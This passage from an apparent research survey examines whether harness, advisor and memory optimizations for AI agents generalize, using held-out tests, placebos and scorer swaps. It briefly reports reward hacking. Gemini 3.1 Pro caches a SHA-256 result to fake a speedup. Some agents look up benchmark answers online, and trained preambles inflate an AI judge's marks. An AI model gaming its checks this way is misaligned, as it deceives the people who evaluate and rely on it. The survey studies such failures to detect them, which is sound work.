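| LiveCode (programming) | 21.0 | 58.1 → 71.8 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH (competition maths) | 12.7 | 54.3 → 66.0 | 11.7 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.1 | 16.9 → 30.8 | 13.9 |
| GDPval (office work) | 8.4 | 43.7 → 52.9 | 9.2 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 17.8 | 41.3 → 56.7 | 15.4 |
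| SWE-bench (software repair) | 13.9 | 47.4 → 52.6 | 5.1 |

The average gain was 13.7 points in training and 11.2 points, about four-fifths as much, on the test tasks. Six of the seven test gains are statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 20 points for AppWorld, which has 168 test tasks, and −8 to 18 points for SWE-bench, which has only 26. Luo and colleagues attribute the small SWE-bench gain to noise rather than overfitting, but its interval includes both zero and the full training gain, so the data are consistent with either explanation.

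The team chose the winner using only training scores, so the test gains contain no selection error. On GDPval, another version gained 11.5 points on the test tasks, compared with the winner's 9.2, but the team still reported the winner.

EverMind AI, the company behind this work, reprints the seven results in *Raven* (2026), a report on its larger agent system, but does not replicate them there. *Raven* acknowledges that the published results leave out some settings of each run, such as the number of rounds and which tasks were used for screening, so outsiders can't reconstruct the runs exactly.

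*HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a smaller case. Its search for a harness used GPT-5.4. The finished harness then raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 8 points on the search tasks and by 3.4 points on held-out tasks, from 70.2% to 73.6%. Sonnet took no part in the search, so lucky attempts by GPT-5.4 can't explain the difference. A small sample might, because the averages imply that the search tasks were only about a tenth of the total.

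### Robots that improved, then stalled

In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for agents that steer a simulated robot from camera images. They split each set of navigation and manipulation tasks evenly into search and held-out episodes and ran ten rounds. In each run, the same model, with either 9 or 27 billion parameters, served as both agent and proposer.

| Tasks and model | Gain on search episodes | Gain on held-out episodes |
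|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 9B | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Navigation, 27B | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| Manipulation, 9B | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Manipulation, 27B | 20.3 | 13.0 |

Each figure in the held-out column is the best held-out score from any round, chosen separately for each type of task, so the apparent transfer may come from selection. Lee and colleagues say that these are retrospective summaries and don't estimate how well a harness chosen on the search episodes would do. The 27B navigation scores come in steps of one thirtieth, which implies 30 held-out episodes per type of task. For ten equally good harnesses at a success rate of two-thirds, the formula above gives an excess of 13 points from selection alone, or about 10 if half the episodes are settled. Luck could therefore account for all of the reported gain of 9.3 points.

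Other evidence suggests that some of the improvement was real. After a blocked move, the share of valid next actions rose from about 44% to 68%, which is a change in behaviour rather than just a lucky total score. Claude Opus 5 also revised the starting harness once, without any search. Because there was only one revision, there were no versions to choose between and so no selection error. This revision raised the 27B model's score by about 7 points over both halves of the navigation tasks. On the manipulation tasks it added less than 3 points, far below the search's gains on either half.

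In several runs, the search score kept rising or held steady in later rounds while the held-out score levelled off or fell. Lee and colleagues read this as the start of overfitting. That fits their account of the edits, in which early rounds added general rules, such as not repeating a blocked move, and later rounds attached more and more conditions to them. Stopping at the best validation score might have kept the general rules without the later conditions.

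### What may explain the difference

The flat result and the HarnessBank gains differ most clearly in what there was to fix. On nearly the same benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B started at 36%, while the models in the July study averaged 63%. Qwen also had one conspicuous fault: it often used up its reasoning allowance and returned nothing. The evolved harness detected the empty reply and tried again with reasoning switched off. On five of the seven benchmarks, a single fault of this kind caused 49% to 88% of the failures. A repair for such a fault should carry over to new tasks, because the fault doesn't depend on any particular question. More computation doesn't explain the gain, at least in programming, where a token budget 16 times as large didn't reproduce it.

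Wang and colleagues explain their result similarly. They say a command line and a simple prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks their models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models' reasoning, which a harness can't fix. But GPT-5.4 mini started at 54% and gained nothing, so room for improvement isn't enough to guarantee a gain.

The studies also differed in which model proposed the changes. In the July study each model revised its own harness, while HarnessBank used a much stronger model to make the revisions. EMHO's agents also revised themselves and seem to have gained in manipulation, so the choice of proposer can't be the whole explanation.

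The size of the search may also explain part of the difference. Five rounds on 45 tasks with one attempt each come to about 225 training attempts, while HarnessBank's comparisons used 780 or more per benchmark. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training tasks directly. Harnesses evolved from 25 and 50 tasks lowered the score on another benchmark by 3.2 and 2.4 points, while those evolved from 75 and 100 tasks raised it by 1.2 and 3.2 points. Each of these changes could be noise, but their direction suggests that 45 training tasks may be too few. No study has varied the model, the proposer and the size of the search one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the difference.

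### New tasks, new benchmarks and real work

How much a test on unseen tasks can reveal depends on where the tasks come from.

| Test tasks | Gap they measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same benchmark | Fitting gap | Patterns found throughout the benchmark; the scorer's errors |
| Tasks from another benchmark | Fitting gap and some of the shift gap | Differences between both benchmarks and real work; any scoring errors they share |
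| Tasks from real use | Fitting gap and shift gap | The scorer's errors |

All the gains in HarnessBank and EMHO are of the first type. If the developer chose the version without looking at the test scores, memorized tasks and lucky selection can't explain these gains. The gains could still come from a trick that works across the whole benchmark, like the recurring option that Ding and colleagues found in LiveMath.

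A second benchmark is a harder test than unseen tasks from the same benchmark, as when s3 was trained on general trivia and tested on medical questions. Xia and colleagues compared the mix of application domains in different sets of tasks, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two parts of the DeepSWE software benchmark differ by 0.13 on average, while DeepSWE and the team's own training tasks, which share no repositories, differ by 0.70.

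They then evolved harnesses on those training tasks with several methods and tested them on DeepSWE, where the starting harness solved 73.2%. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the training tasks and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. To see why, let $p_0$ be the original success rate, $r$ the share of failures that the new harness turns into successes, and $q$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in score is

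$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q.$$

At $p_0 = 0.732$, the score rises only if $q$ is less than 37% of $r$. Meta-Harness fixed 47% of the failures ($r$) and broke 23% of the successes ($q$), so $q$ was about 49% of $r$ and the score fell. A strong agent has far more successes to lose than failures to fix, so a harness full of extra instructions can easily do net harm.

Some of these changes happen by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on half the tasks and always gets the same result on the rest, running the same harness twice would turn about 12.5% of all attempts from failure to success and another 12.5% from success to failure. The shares for Self-Harness, a rival method, were 13.3% and 13.0%, about what would be expected from a harness that changed nothing.

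TransHarness, the team's own method, is designed to intervene only when the agent's situation calls for it. It fixed about as many failures but broke fewer successes, for a net gain of 3.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to 8.8). The team's best result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was a gain of 5.6 points (95% interval −1.1 to 12.4). Neither result would be convincing alone, but the method raised scores in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by 3.5 points on average. The combinations share tasks, so they aren't 12 independent tests, but the pattern makes a small real gain likely.

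Tasks from real use would close the shift gap only while use stays the same. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) left the model and tasks unchanged but kept adding tools, written skills or specialist agents for the agent to call on. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4% respectively, even though everything those tasks required was still available. Letting the agent learn from experience along the way helped inconsistently. A test score may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent performs six months later, and a developer who adds tools has to test again.

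### A testing protocol

1. **Separate the data first.** Divide the tasks at random into training, validation and test sets before the search begins, and keep close relatives together, such as bugs from the same repository. Decide how small a gain matters and size the test set to match. Under the assumptions used for the 34 tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain takes about 390 tasks with two attempts each, or about 80 with ten. If the tool helps some tasks much more than others, it takes more.

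2. **Ration the validation set.** Give the search only a total score, and record how many times it asks for one.

3. **Fix the final version.** Freeze the tool, the agent, the scorer and the number of attempts, and write down what the test is supposed to show.

4. **Test once.** Run the agent on every test task with the final tool and with the starting one. Add the starting tool with as much computation as the final one uses, since extra attempts may explain the gain. If the result leads to another change in the tool, find new test tasks.

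5. **Report paired differences with an interval.** Average the attempts within each task, subtract the starting score from the final one to get $d_i$, and report

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of tasks, not attempts. With fewer than about 30 tasks, replace 1.96 with the slightly larger value from Student's $t$ distribution. Give the number of tasks that improved and the number that got worse as well, because a small average can hide many of both.

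## Replacing the tool, the agent or the scorer

A held-out test measures the size of a gain on new tasks but doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, a developer can replace the tool, the agent or the scorer while keeping the other two and the tasks the same. If the gain disappears, it depended on the replaced part.

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues argue for testing a tool's contribution by replacing the tool. They note that a score can rise because of better reasoning, better use of the tool, a better tool or a lucky combination. A counterfactual comparison isolates the tool's contribution, and they want every paper on agent adaptation to report one. However, few benchmarks exist for trained tools, so each team chooses its own baseline, and that choice can considerably change the tool's measured contribution.

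### What to put in the tool's place

The baseline that matters most to users is no tool at all, because it shows what they gain by installing one. But that gain combines several effects. Let $T_0$ be the tool before training and $P$ a placebo, which has the same form, length and cost as the tool but nothing relevant to the task. If $J(T)$ is the agent's average mark with tool $T$, then

$$J(T) - J(\varnothing) = \underbrace{[J(T) - J(T_0)]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{[J(T_0) - J(P)]}_{\text{untrained content}} + \underbrace{[J(P) - J(\varnothing)]}_{\text{form and cost}}.$$

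*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) shows how much the untrained version of a tool can contribute. The tool is a 9-billion-parameter advisor, and the frozen agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The advisor was trained to read ten of the agent's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and write one prompt for the agent to use on every question of that kind. Its reward is the agent's accuracy with the new prompt on the same ten questions, so it could earn reward by copying right answers from the attempts into the prompt. Copying wouldn't help on the separate test questions used to measure the gains below.

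| Benchmark | Gain with untrained advisor | Gain with trained advisor | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 5.5 | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 4.4 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 17.1 | 41.4 | 24.3 |

The untrained advisor produced between a third and two-fifths of each gain. Its share on PlanBench was probably higher, because one of its ten prompts was unreadable and scored zero. If that prompt is excluded, the advisor's gain would be about 19.6 points.

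The untrained version is a poor choice as the only baseline, though. With the tax advisor that Asawa and colleagues trained, GPT-4.1 mini scored 24.8 points higher than with the untrained advisor but only 12.0 points higher than with no advisor, because the untrained advisor had made the agent worse.

### Placebo tools

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, shows how to build a placebo. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, for cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing reports. For each skill, Huang prepared a placebo about setting up office supplies. It had the same kind of headings as the original and was within 1% of its length. Random text would have been a worse control, because it could distract a model in ways a real skill would not.

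Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks and passed 68.3% without a skill, 67.5% with the real skills and 66.9% with the placebos. The real skills beat the placebos by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Nobody had optimized these skills against a score, so there was no inflated gain to explain. Huang also warns that unrelated instructions can themselves do harm. A tool that did less harm than its placebo would look useful, so a developer also needs to compare the tool with no tool.

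*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) requires a tool to beat first the baseline and then its placebo. A tool that beats only the baseline owes its gain to form. The study had small frozen models retry programming tasks they had failed, using a prompt based on error patterns learned from earlier failures. The placebo kept the prompt's structure but removed its task-related content. With four attempts at each of 40 hard cases, the models solved 10 with the learned prompt and 12 with the placebo. A difference of two cases is well within chance, and İşcan doesn't claim that the prompts are equally good. But without the placebo, the 10 solved cases might have looked like evidence that the error patterns helped.

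Content did matter in two studies of agents with memory. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents notes from earlier tasks and, as a control, a passage about a woman cooking dumplings and a sleeping cat, which was not matched to the notes in length. With the control passage, three models' solve rates were 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points lower than with no memory. None of these drops was clearly different from zero, but no model improved, so extra text can't explain the benefit of real notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used a stricter control, replacing an agent's saved notes halfway through a task with notes of equal length from another task. This cut the success rate by 11.5 points, and erasing the notes cut it by 14.1, so the wrong notes were little better than none.

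The placebo has to suit the tool. A searcher's placebo could return the same number of documents on another subject. An advisor's could give advice written for a different question, like the mismatched hints Labiad and colleagues tried. If the tool makes extra calls to the agent, the placebo should make as many, for the same reason that an evolved harness needs a compute-matched baseline.

Beating a placebo shows that the tool's specific content affects the score, but not that the content is useful. A leaked answer would beat any placebo. The preambles that Alazraki and colleagues trained to raise a judge's marks also beat one, since random strings of the same length had no effect.

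### When the agent reacts to the change

Jiang and colleagues qualify their own recommendation by noting that swapping a tool assumes the parts of a system are roughly independent, but agents behave differently when tool quality changes. An agent trained with a good tool may do worse with a basic one than an agent trained with the basic tool from the start.

The study of saved notes may be an example. Its agent learned to use its memory files during training, so the 14.1-point drop could overstate the benefit of memory for an agent that had learned to work without it.

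Freezing the agent removes most of this problem, because the agent never trained with the tool. The agent can still react during a task, perhaps by searching again when the first documents are poor, but users will see the same reaction, so the measured effect should include it. The problem is worse for a harness whose prompts, memory and tools evolved together. Replacing only the search tool would leave prompts written for the old one, so the drop in score would overstate the old tool's contribution.

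As a complement, the survey proposes making the tool gradually worse during evaluation and recording how the score responds. It reports no experiment of this kind, and the design needs some care. Suppose a developer replaces the tool's output with a placebo on a random fraction $\lambda$ of tasks. The expected score is

$$J(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,J(T) + \lambda\,J(P),$$

which is a straight line between two points the developer already has. The intermediate steps reveal nothing new.

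The test is informative only if the developer damages the tool's output within each task, for example by removing a searcher's nine documents one at a time or deleting advice sentence by sentence. A steady decline in the score would suggest that the agent draws on many parts of the output. If the score held steady and then collapsed when one sentence was removed, the score depended mostly on that sentence. The sentence might leak the answer or supply the one fact the agent lacked, and someone would have to read it to tell which.

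### Moving the tool to another agent

Singhal and colleagues also tried their puzzle advisor with five agents it had not trained with. For each one, the advisor read that agent's attempts and wrote ten new prompts. The experiment therefore tests whether the advisor's skill at writing prompts transfers to new agents, not whether a prompt written for one agent helps another.

| Agent | Average gain on Enigmata (points) |
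|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, used in training | 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The best of the ten prompts gained 8.5 points with GPT-5 nano and 2.8 with Gemma. However, these prompts were chosen by their test scores, so the gains partly reflect luck.

The advisor's skill seems largely specific to the gpt-oss models. This may be because the team chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves when it reasons for longer, then ran it at low reasoning effort. A sample prompt from training on one of the other benchmarks forbids guessing and tells the agent not to reduce its effort on hard problems. Such instructions could help a model that stops too early but do little for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 32,000 tokens for thinking. But GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma also ran at low effort and their scores still fell,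 so this can't be the whole explanation. Running gpt-oss-20b at a higher effort setting with the original prompt would show how much of the 16.8 points came from extra reasoning.

A harness moved between models more successfully in *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), from ByteDance. An optimizing agent used 100 development questions to revise the harness of Pistis-27B-Agentic, a model that answers questions by searching for text and images. The final harness makes the model keep a list of candidate answers with the evidence for and against each. The team then tested this harness once on 500 separate questions, with the same limit of 15 searches and page visits as the original harness.

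| Agent | Original harness (%) | Optimized harness (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistis-27B-Agentic, used in the search | 26.8 | 28.6 | 1.8 |
| Seed-2.1-turbo | 27.6 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 4.0 |

With GPT-5.5, the new harness corrected 47 answers but made 27 correct ones wrong, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 7.4 points for the gain. If the other two models changed a similar number of answers, their gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Pistis answered only nine more questions correctly. The harness also raised Pistis's scores on three other search benchmarks, by 0.4, 1.7 and 1.0 points. The gains are small, but all six scores rose, which would not happen if the harness had merely memorized its development questions.

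In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks and the agent in stages. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the harness around Meituan's LongCat-2.0 in four rounds, using three tasks about optimizing computer systems. The average score on those tasks rose by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same harness raised LongCat's score by 0.06 on other tasks of that type and GPT-5.5's score by 0.03 on tasks of that type. It brought no clear gain on other types of task.

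The drop from 0.12 to 0.06 is what fitting to three tasks would produce. The smaller gain with GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.5 had less room to improve. With the standard harness, it averaged 0.663 across the study's 36 tasks, against 0.572 for LongCat. The harness's content is also ambiguous. One rule tells the agent to save the best verified version and restore it before finishing, which is good practice on any task. Another tells it to identify what the verifier actually rewards, which could lead it to the real goal or to a loophole.

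### When a useful tool doesn't transfer

A tool can fail to transfer because it suits its original agent well. BGM, the bridge model described earlier, is an example. In *Bridging the Preference Gap between Retrievers and LLMs*, Ke, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained this 11-billion-parameter model to connect a frozen search engine to PaLM 2-S, a frozen Google model. BGM reads the top five passages and decides which to pass on and in what order. In the second stage of training, its reward was the quality of PaLM 2-S's output.

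On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 25.8% with ordinary retrieval to 35.6% with the bridge, which is the 38% relative gain that the survey cites. But PaLM 2-S scored 28.0% with no passages, so ordinary retrieval had lowered its score. Compared with the agent alone, the bridge added 7.6 points, a relative gain of 27%.

The team then gave the bridge to a smaller model, PaLM 2-XXS, and compared it with a bridge trained for that model.

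| Passages given to PaLM 2-XXS | Natural Questions (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 31.9 | 23.2 |
| Chosen by the bridge trained with PaLM 2-S | 30.6 | 24.6 |
| Chosen by the bridge trained with PaLM 2-XXS | 39.9 | 28.7 |

The transferred bridge did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval on one set of questions and slightly better on the other. The smaller model's own bridge gained 8.0 and 5.5 points, so choosing passages clearly helped this model, but the choices had to be different from the transferred bridge's.

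One test question suggests why. None of the five passages contained the answer, so the bridge passed on nothing, and PaLM 2-S answered correctly from memory. A bridge that learns when its agent can answer without passages helps that agent. PaLM 2-XXS remembers much less, as the first row of the table shows, so withholding passages would often leave it without the information it needs to answer.

Memory written by one model can also work poorly for another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model did worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes contained the first model's stylistic shortcuts along with knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues found that lessons written by GLM-5.2 helped GLM-5.2 but not LongCat-2.0. GLM-5.2 also lost its gains when it used LongCat's lessons instead of its own.

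In all these cases, the right way to test the tool's value is to run the original agent with it on new tasks, where the bridge did well. Transfer to other models doesn't prove that a tool is useful, because the preambles trained to raise a judge's scores transferred just as s3's searcher did.

### Marking the same answers again

Replacing the scorer often takes the least work, because a developer can rescore saved answers without running the agent again. The new scorer should be unlikely to share the old one's suspected fault.

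A stricter scoring rule is easy to apply and is useful when the old one may have been lenient. But it may mark correct answers wrong because of their form, as exact match did with s3's longer replies.

For software, a developer can add hidden tests. İşcan screens programs with public tests but counts a case as truly solved only if a single program passes those and other tests left out of the prompt. But hidden tests have to block the shortcut itself. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written itself a lesson from an earlier task that recommended "semantic mocking". Its next task was to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. It computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it and returned it during the timed run. Its best score in three attempts rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster. The timed run needed data the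 agent had not yet seen. Using the same secret data in the warm-up and the timed run wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have stored that fingerprint too.

Hidden tests also fail to detect when an agent gets the right answer in the wrong way. Jiang and colleagues mention agents that scored well by finding benchmark answers online. Inspecting the agents' logs exposed this, but checking their answers could not have exposed it.

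For open-ended work, the usual alternative is a judge from another model family. Switching families removes a judge's preference for its own writing, but the survey lists other biases that families may share, including a preference for long answers. According to the survey, judges may also give extra credit to long records with many tool calls, even when the calls were redundant. This is a particular risk for tools, since they often make agents write and do more.

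### What disagreement proves

If two scorers are trying to measure the same thing and disagree about an answer, one of them is wrong. The same reasoning applies to gains. Let $g$ be the true gain and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the gains under two scorers. Then

$$|g_1 - g| + |g_2 - g| \ge |g_1 - g_2|,$$

so at least one scorer misstates the gain by half the difference or more. With the trained preambles, the judge saw a gain of 0.64 points and human raters saw 0.02. At least one of them was therefore wrong by 0.31 or more. The formula can't tell us which one. The answer key for the maths questions pointed to the judge, because the share of correct answers had not risen.

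Agreement provides no such bound, because both scorers can make the same mistake. Disagreement is also weaker evidence of error when the scorers measure different things. A rule that requires a bare answer and a judge that accepts a full sentence can score the same response differently, and both scores can be correct under their own criteria.

Human marking is expensive, so the survey recommends that people spot-check the runs with high rewards. This is good for finding tricks but poor for measuring a tool's value. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers with and without a tool, and people then check them all.

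| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 50 | 70 |
| Accepted, and people agree | 45 | 47 |
| Rejected, but people say right | 6 | 1 |
| Right according to people | 51 | 48 |

The agent gave three fewer right answers with the tool, but the judge rejected only one right answer instead of six, so the number of accepted right answers rose by two. People who checked only the accepted answers would correctly find that most of the 20-point gain was false, but they would wrongly conclude that the tool had produced two more right answers. Estimating utility requires marking a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers, without knowing which ones came from the agent with the tool.

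### Reading the results together

Each pattern below has a likely explanation and at least one plausible rival.

| Result | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears on new tasks from the same benchmark | The tool fitted the training tasks, or won by luck | The tool helps less on the new tasks because they are harder |
| A placebo produces the same gain | Extra text or computation did the work | The placebo contains useful general advice |
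| The trained tool beats its untrained version but not the agent alone | Training only repaired harm that the tool was doing | The tool helps some tasks and harms others |
| The gain survives new tasks but disappears under human marking | The tool exploits the scorer | The raters missed an improvement that is hard to see |
| The gain survives new tasks and other judges, but not an answer key | The judges share a preference | The key rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form |
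| The gain disappears with another agent | The tool suits the first agent's habits or gaps | The second agent has little room to improve |

In every row, chance could also explain the result. To show that a gain has disappeared, the new result must be clearly smaller than the old one, and failing to reach significance doesn't establish that. The Pistis harness produced a significant gain with GPT-5.5 but probably not with Pistis itself. The two gains differ by 2.2 points, and if both are about equally uncertain, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4. The data are equally consistent with the harness helping both models by the same amount and with stronger models making better use of it, a possibility the report raises.

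## Training methods that leave less room for inflation

The tests described so far detect inflation after developers have built the tool. They can also make inflated gains harder to achieve by changing what the tool may output, which tasks it trains on, how it may be edited or what earns the reward.

### Limiting what the tool can output

A trained tool can't write the answer if it can't write text. *FORGE* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a tool, a small router that reads a question and decides what help a frozen model should get with it.

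The router chooses what the model reads and how it reasons. It can give the model the question alone, or add either a summary of up to 140 words or three full passages. A fixed search engine finds the passages, and a fixed program picks the sentences for the summary. The router can have the model answer at once or instruct it to think step by step. If the model has an adjustable reasoning budget, the router can instead set it to 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. Models with an adjustable budget therefore have 12 possible actions, and the others have 6.

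The reward for taking action $a$ on question $x$ is

$$U(x,a) = F_1(x,a) - 0.1\,c_{\text{in}}(a) - 0.2\,c_{\text{out}}(x,a),$$

where $F_1$ measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the two costs are the tokens read and written, scaled by the largest values in the dataset. Training has three stages:

1. The frozen model answers 1,500 questions with each form of help, and the team records the $F_1$ and cost of every answer.
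2. The router learns to choose each form with probability proportional to $e^{U(x,a)}$. If only the full passages lead to a right answer, and we ignore costs, they get a probability of 58% and the other two forms 21% each.
3. GRPO refines the router on all 6 or 12 actions, with eight attempts per question and 1.28 million calls to the frozen model. A penalty keeps the router close to its state after the second stage.

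With Qwen3-8B as the frozen model, the average $F_1$ on five sets of test questions was 59.5, against 57.1 when the model always got the full passages. With Mistral-7B it was 50.1 against 47.2. Exact match rose by 2.0 and 2.3 points, so longer replies don't fully explain the gain. The answers used 45% and 42% fewer tokens, not counting four extra calls the router makes to see how the model handles a new question. With those calls included, the reduction for Qwen3-8B is 11%, and a typical answer takes more than twice as long to produce. A lighter router that makes no extra calls still reached an average $F_1$ of 58.7 with Qwen3-8B and 49.1 with Mistral-7B.

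The restriction removes most of the shortcuts described in the earlier sections. A choice among six actions carries at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information per question, too little to spell out a memorized name or date. The router can't add vocabulary that a judge rewards or tell the model to list every candidate. Unlike s3's searcher, it also can't favor a document just for containing the right name.

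However, 2.6 bits are enough to signal the answer to a multiple-choice question. FEVER, one of the five test sets, asks for one of three verdicts on a claim. If a model tended to give one verdict whenever it had no passages, a router could learn to withhold them from claims it expected to have that verdict. The results show no sign of this. With Qwen3-8B, always giving the summary scored slightly higher on FEVER than using the router (81.8 against 80.5).

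The best evidence for the restriction comes from a run in which a judging model supplied every training reward. That router scored 58.6 against the answer key and kept about three-fifths of the gain over full passages. By contrast, the preamble generator that Alazraki and colleagues trained on a judge's marks produced no gain against an answer key. The two studies used different tasks and judges, and Xiao and colleagues used settings they had tuned on questions with known answers. Still, I would expect this difference if a router has few ways to raise a judge's marks except by helping the model.

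The router can still fit one agent too closely. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 78.5 on FEVER using the router trained with Qwen3-8B, compared with 85.3 when it always received full passages. The restriction also rules out useful help, such as pointing out an overlooked tax deduction.

Developers who need written advice can restrict its content instead. The advisor in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* fills in a fixed form from a set vocabulary, which ranges from 6 directives for a shopping benchmark to 103 for a finance one. Developers can also allow free text but forbid anything close to the answer. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) tested this on software repair, although it trained the agent itself and used the hints as a temporary aid. Hints that named the code to change raised success during training, but the agent then solved only 32.7% of test tasks without them.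 It solved 38.3% without hints when the training hints had explained when and why a repair strategy applies, with no file paths, names or code.

### Widening the training tasks

A harness has to be code, so it can't be restricted to a short list of permitted outputs. A developer can instead train it on several benchmarks, so that narrow tricks raise the score less. Exploiting LiveMath's recurring option helps a harness a great deal if it trains on LiveMath alone, but much less if LiveMath supplies only a fifth of the tasks. A rule that suits one benchmark may also lower the score on the others. In *AdviSD* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimized on one benchmark lowered the agent's score on every part of the other benchmarks tested.

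In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had an agent rewrite its own harness, which began as a 49-line program, using tasks from five benchmarks that include command-line work, software repair and customer service for a bank. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each benchmark, then read the records and revised the harness. The outer program kept any new version that ran properly, without comparing scores, so the final harness was not picked from many candidates because of a lucky score.

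| Agent | Held-out score, before and after (%) | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 → 59.01 | 5.26 | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 → 60.64 | 4.95 | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 → 55.12 | 1.93 | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 → 37.24 | −9.23 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are averages of three separate runs, which ended within a point of each other. This is unusually good evidence that a harness gain is repeatable.

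Xu also ran one of the GPT-5.6 Sol harnesses on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of that came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness passed on the full output of every command, so a single broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the attempt. The new harness truncates long outputs, which is a real improvement that would help on any task with long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which is not clearly different from zero. The 12.5-point gain therefore mostly reflects the repair of one bug rather than a general improvement.

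Accepting every version that runs can let harmful edits through. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted old messages to save space, including users' requests. The agent then took longer because it lacked the information, and Luna wrongly identified this as useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A rule like the one in *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), which accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on separate validation questions, would probably have prevented this.

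Xu's study shows that a search over mixed tasks can produce gains that hold up. Xu did not run the same search on one benchmark at a time, so the study cannot show how much the mixing contributed.

### Guiding the edits

Xu's earliest runs did not limit edit size, and the harness accumulated many patterns that applied only to individual tasks. Xu then capped the number of new lines at 500 in the first round and lowered the cap to 100 by the fifth.

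*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restricts what an edit may contain. Its generalization gate forbids naming a task, a test or a private part of the code under repair, as well as code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Each new rule must state when it applies, in terms the agent can check on an unfamiliar task. For example, the gate would reject an instruction to make one named branch of a program handle another format, but it would accept the advice that a shared function should be corrected if it passes a wrong value to several callers.

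After a failure, the agent also reports what it found hard about the harness, once before learning the result and once after. The program discards any complaint that the record of the attempt doesn't support. The proposer then edits the executable parts and the written guidance in two separate versions, and merges the useful changes from the weaker version into the stronger one.

The team evolved harnesses for GPT-5.4 on 50 repairs from SWE-bench Verified and tested them on the other 450. They compared them with the bare starting harness and with AHE, and also tested their own steps by adding them one at a time.

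| Harness | Rounds | 50 training tasks (%) | 450 held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| Gate only | 2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Gate and agent's reports | 12 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| All three steps | 5 | 66.0 | 60.4 |

AHE kept about a third of its training gain on the held-out tasks, and the full method kept nearly three-quarters. The gate alone kept even more, 6.8 of 8.0 points. Adding the agent's reports raised the training score by 4 points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6, so richer feedback seems to have given the proposer more to overfit to. The last two rows have identical training scores, so a developer couldn't use those scores to choose between the two harnesses.

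With one attempt per held-out task, and assuming as in the earlier calculations that half the tasks are settled in advance, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 5.7-point lead over AHE, but it could explain the full method's 2.0-point lead over the gate alone. The gate, which is the simplest part of the method, may account for most of the improvement.

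The gate is a set of instructions in the proposer's prompt, so it also depends on the proposer's judgment. It should catch a lookup table, but it might well pass a rule that names no task, such as SkillOpt's preference for stronger results on LiveMath. The 450 test tasks can't reveal a fault like this, because randomly splitting one benchmark puts bugs from the same repositories in both the training and test sets. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, Django.

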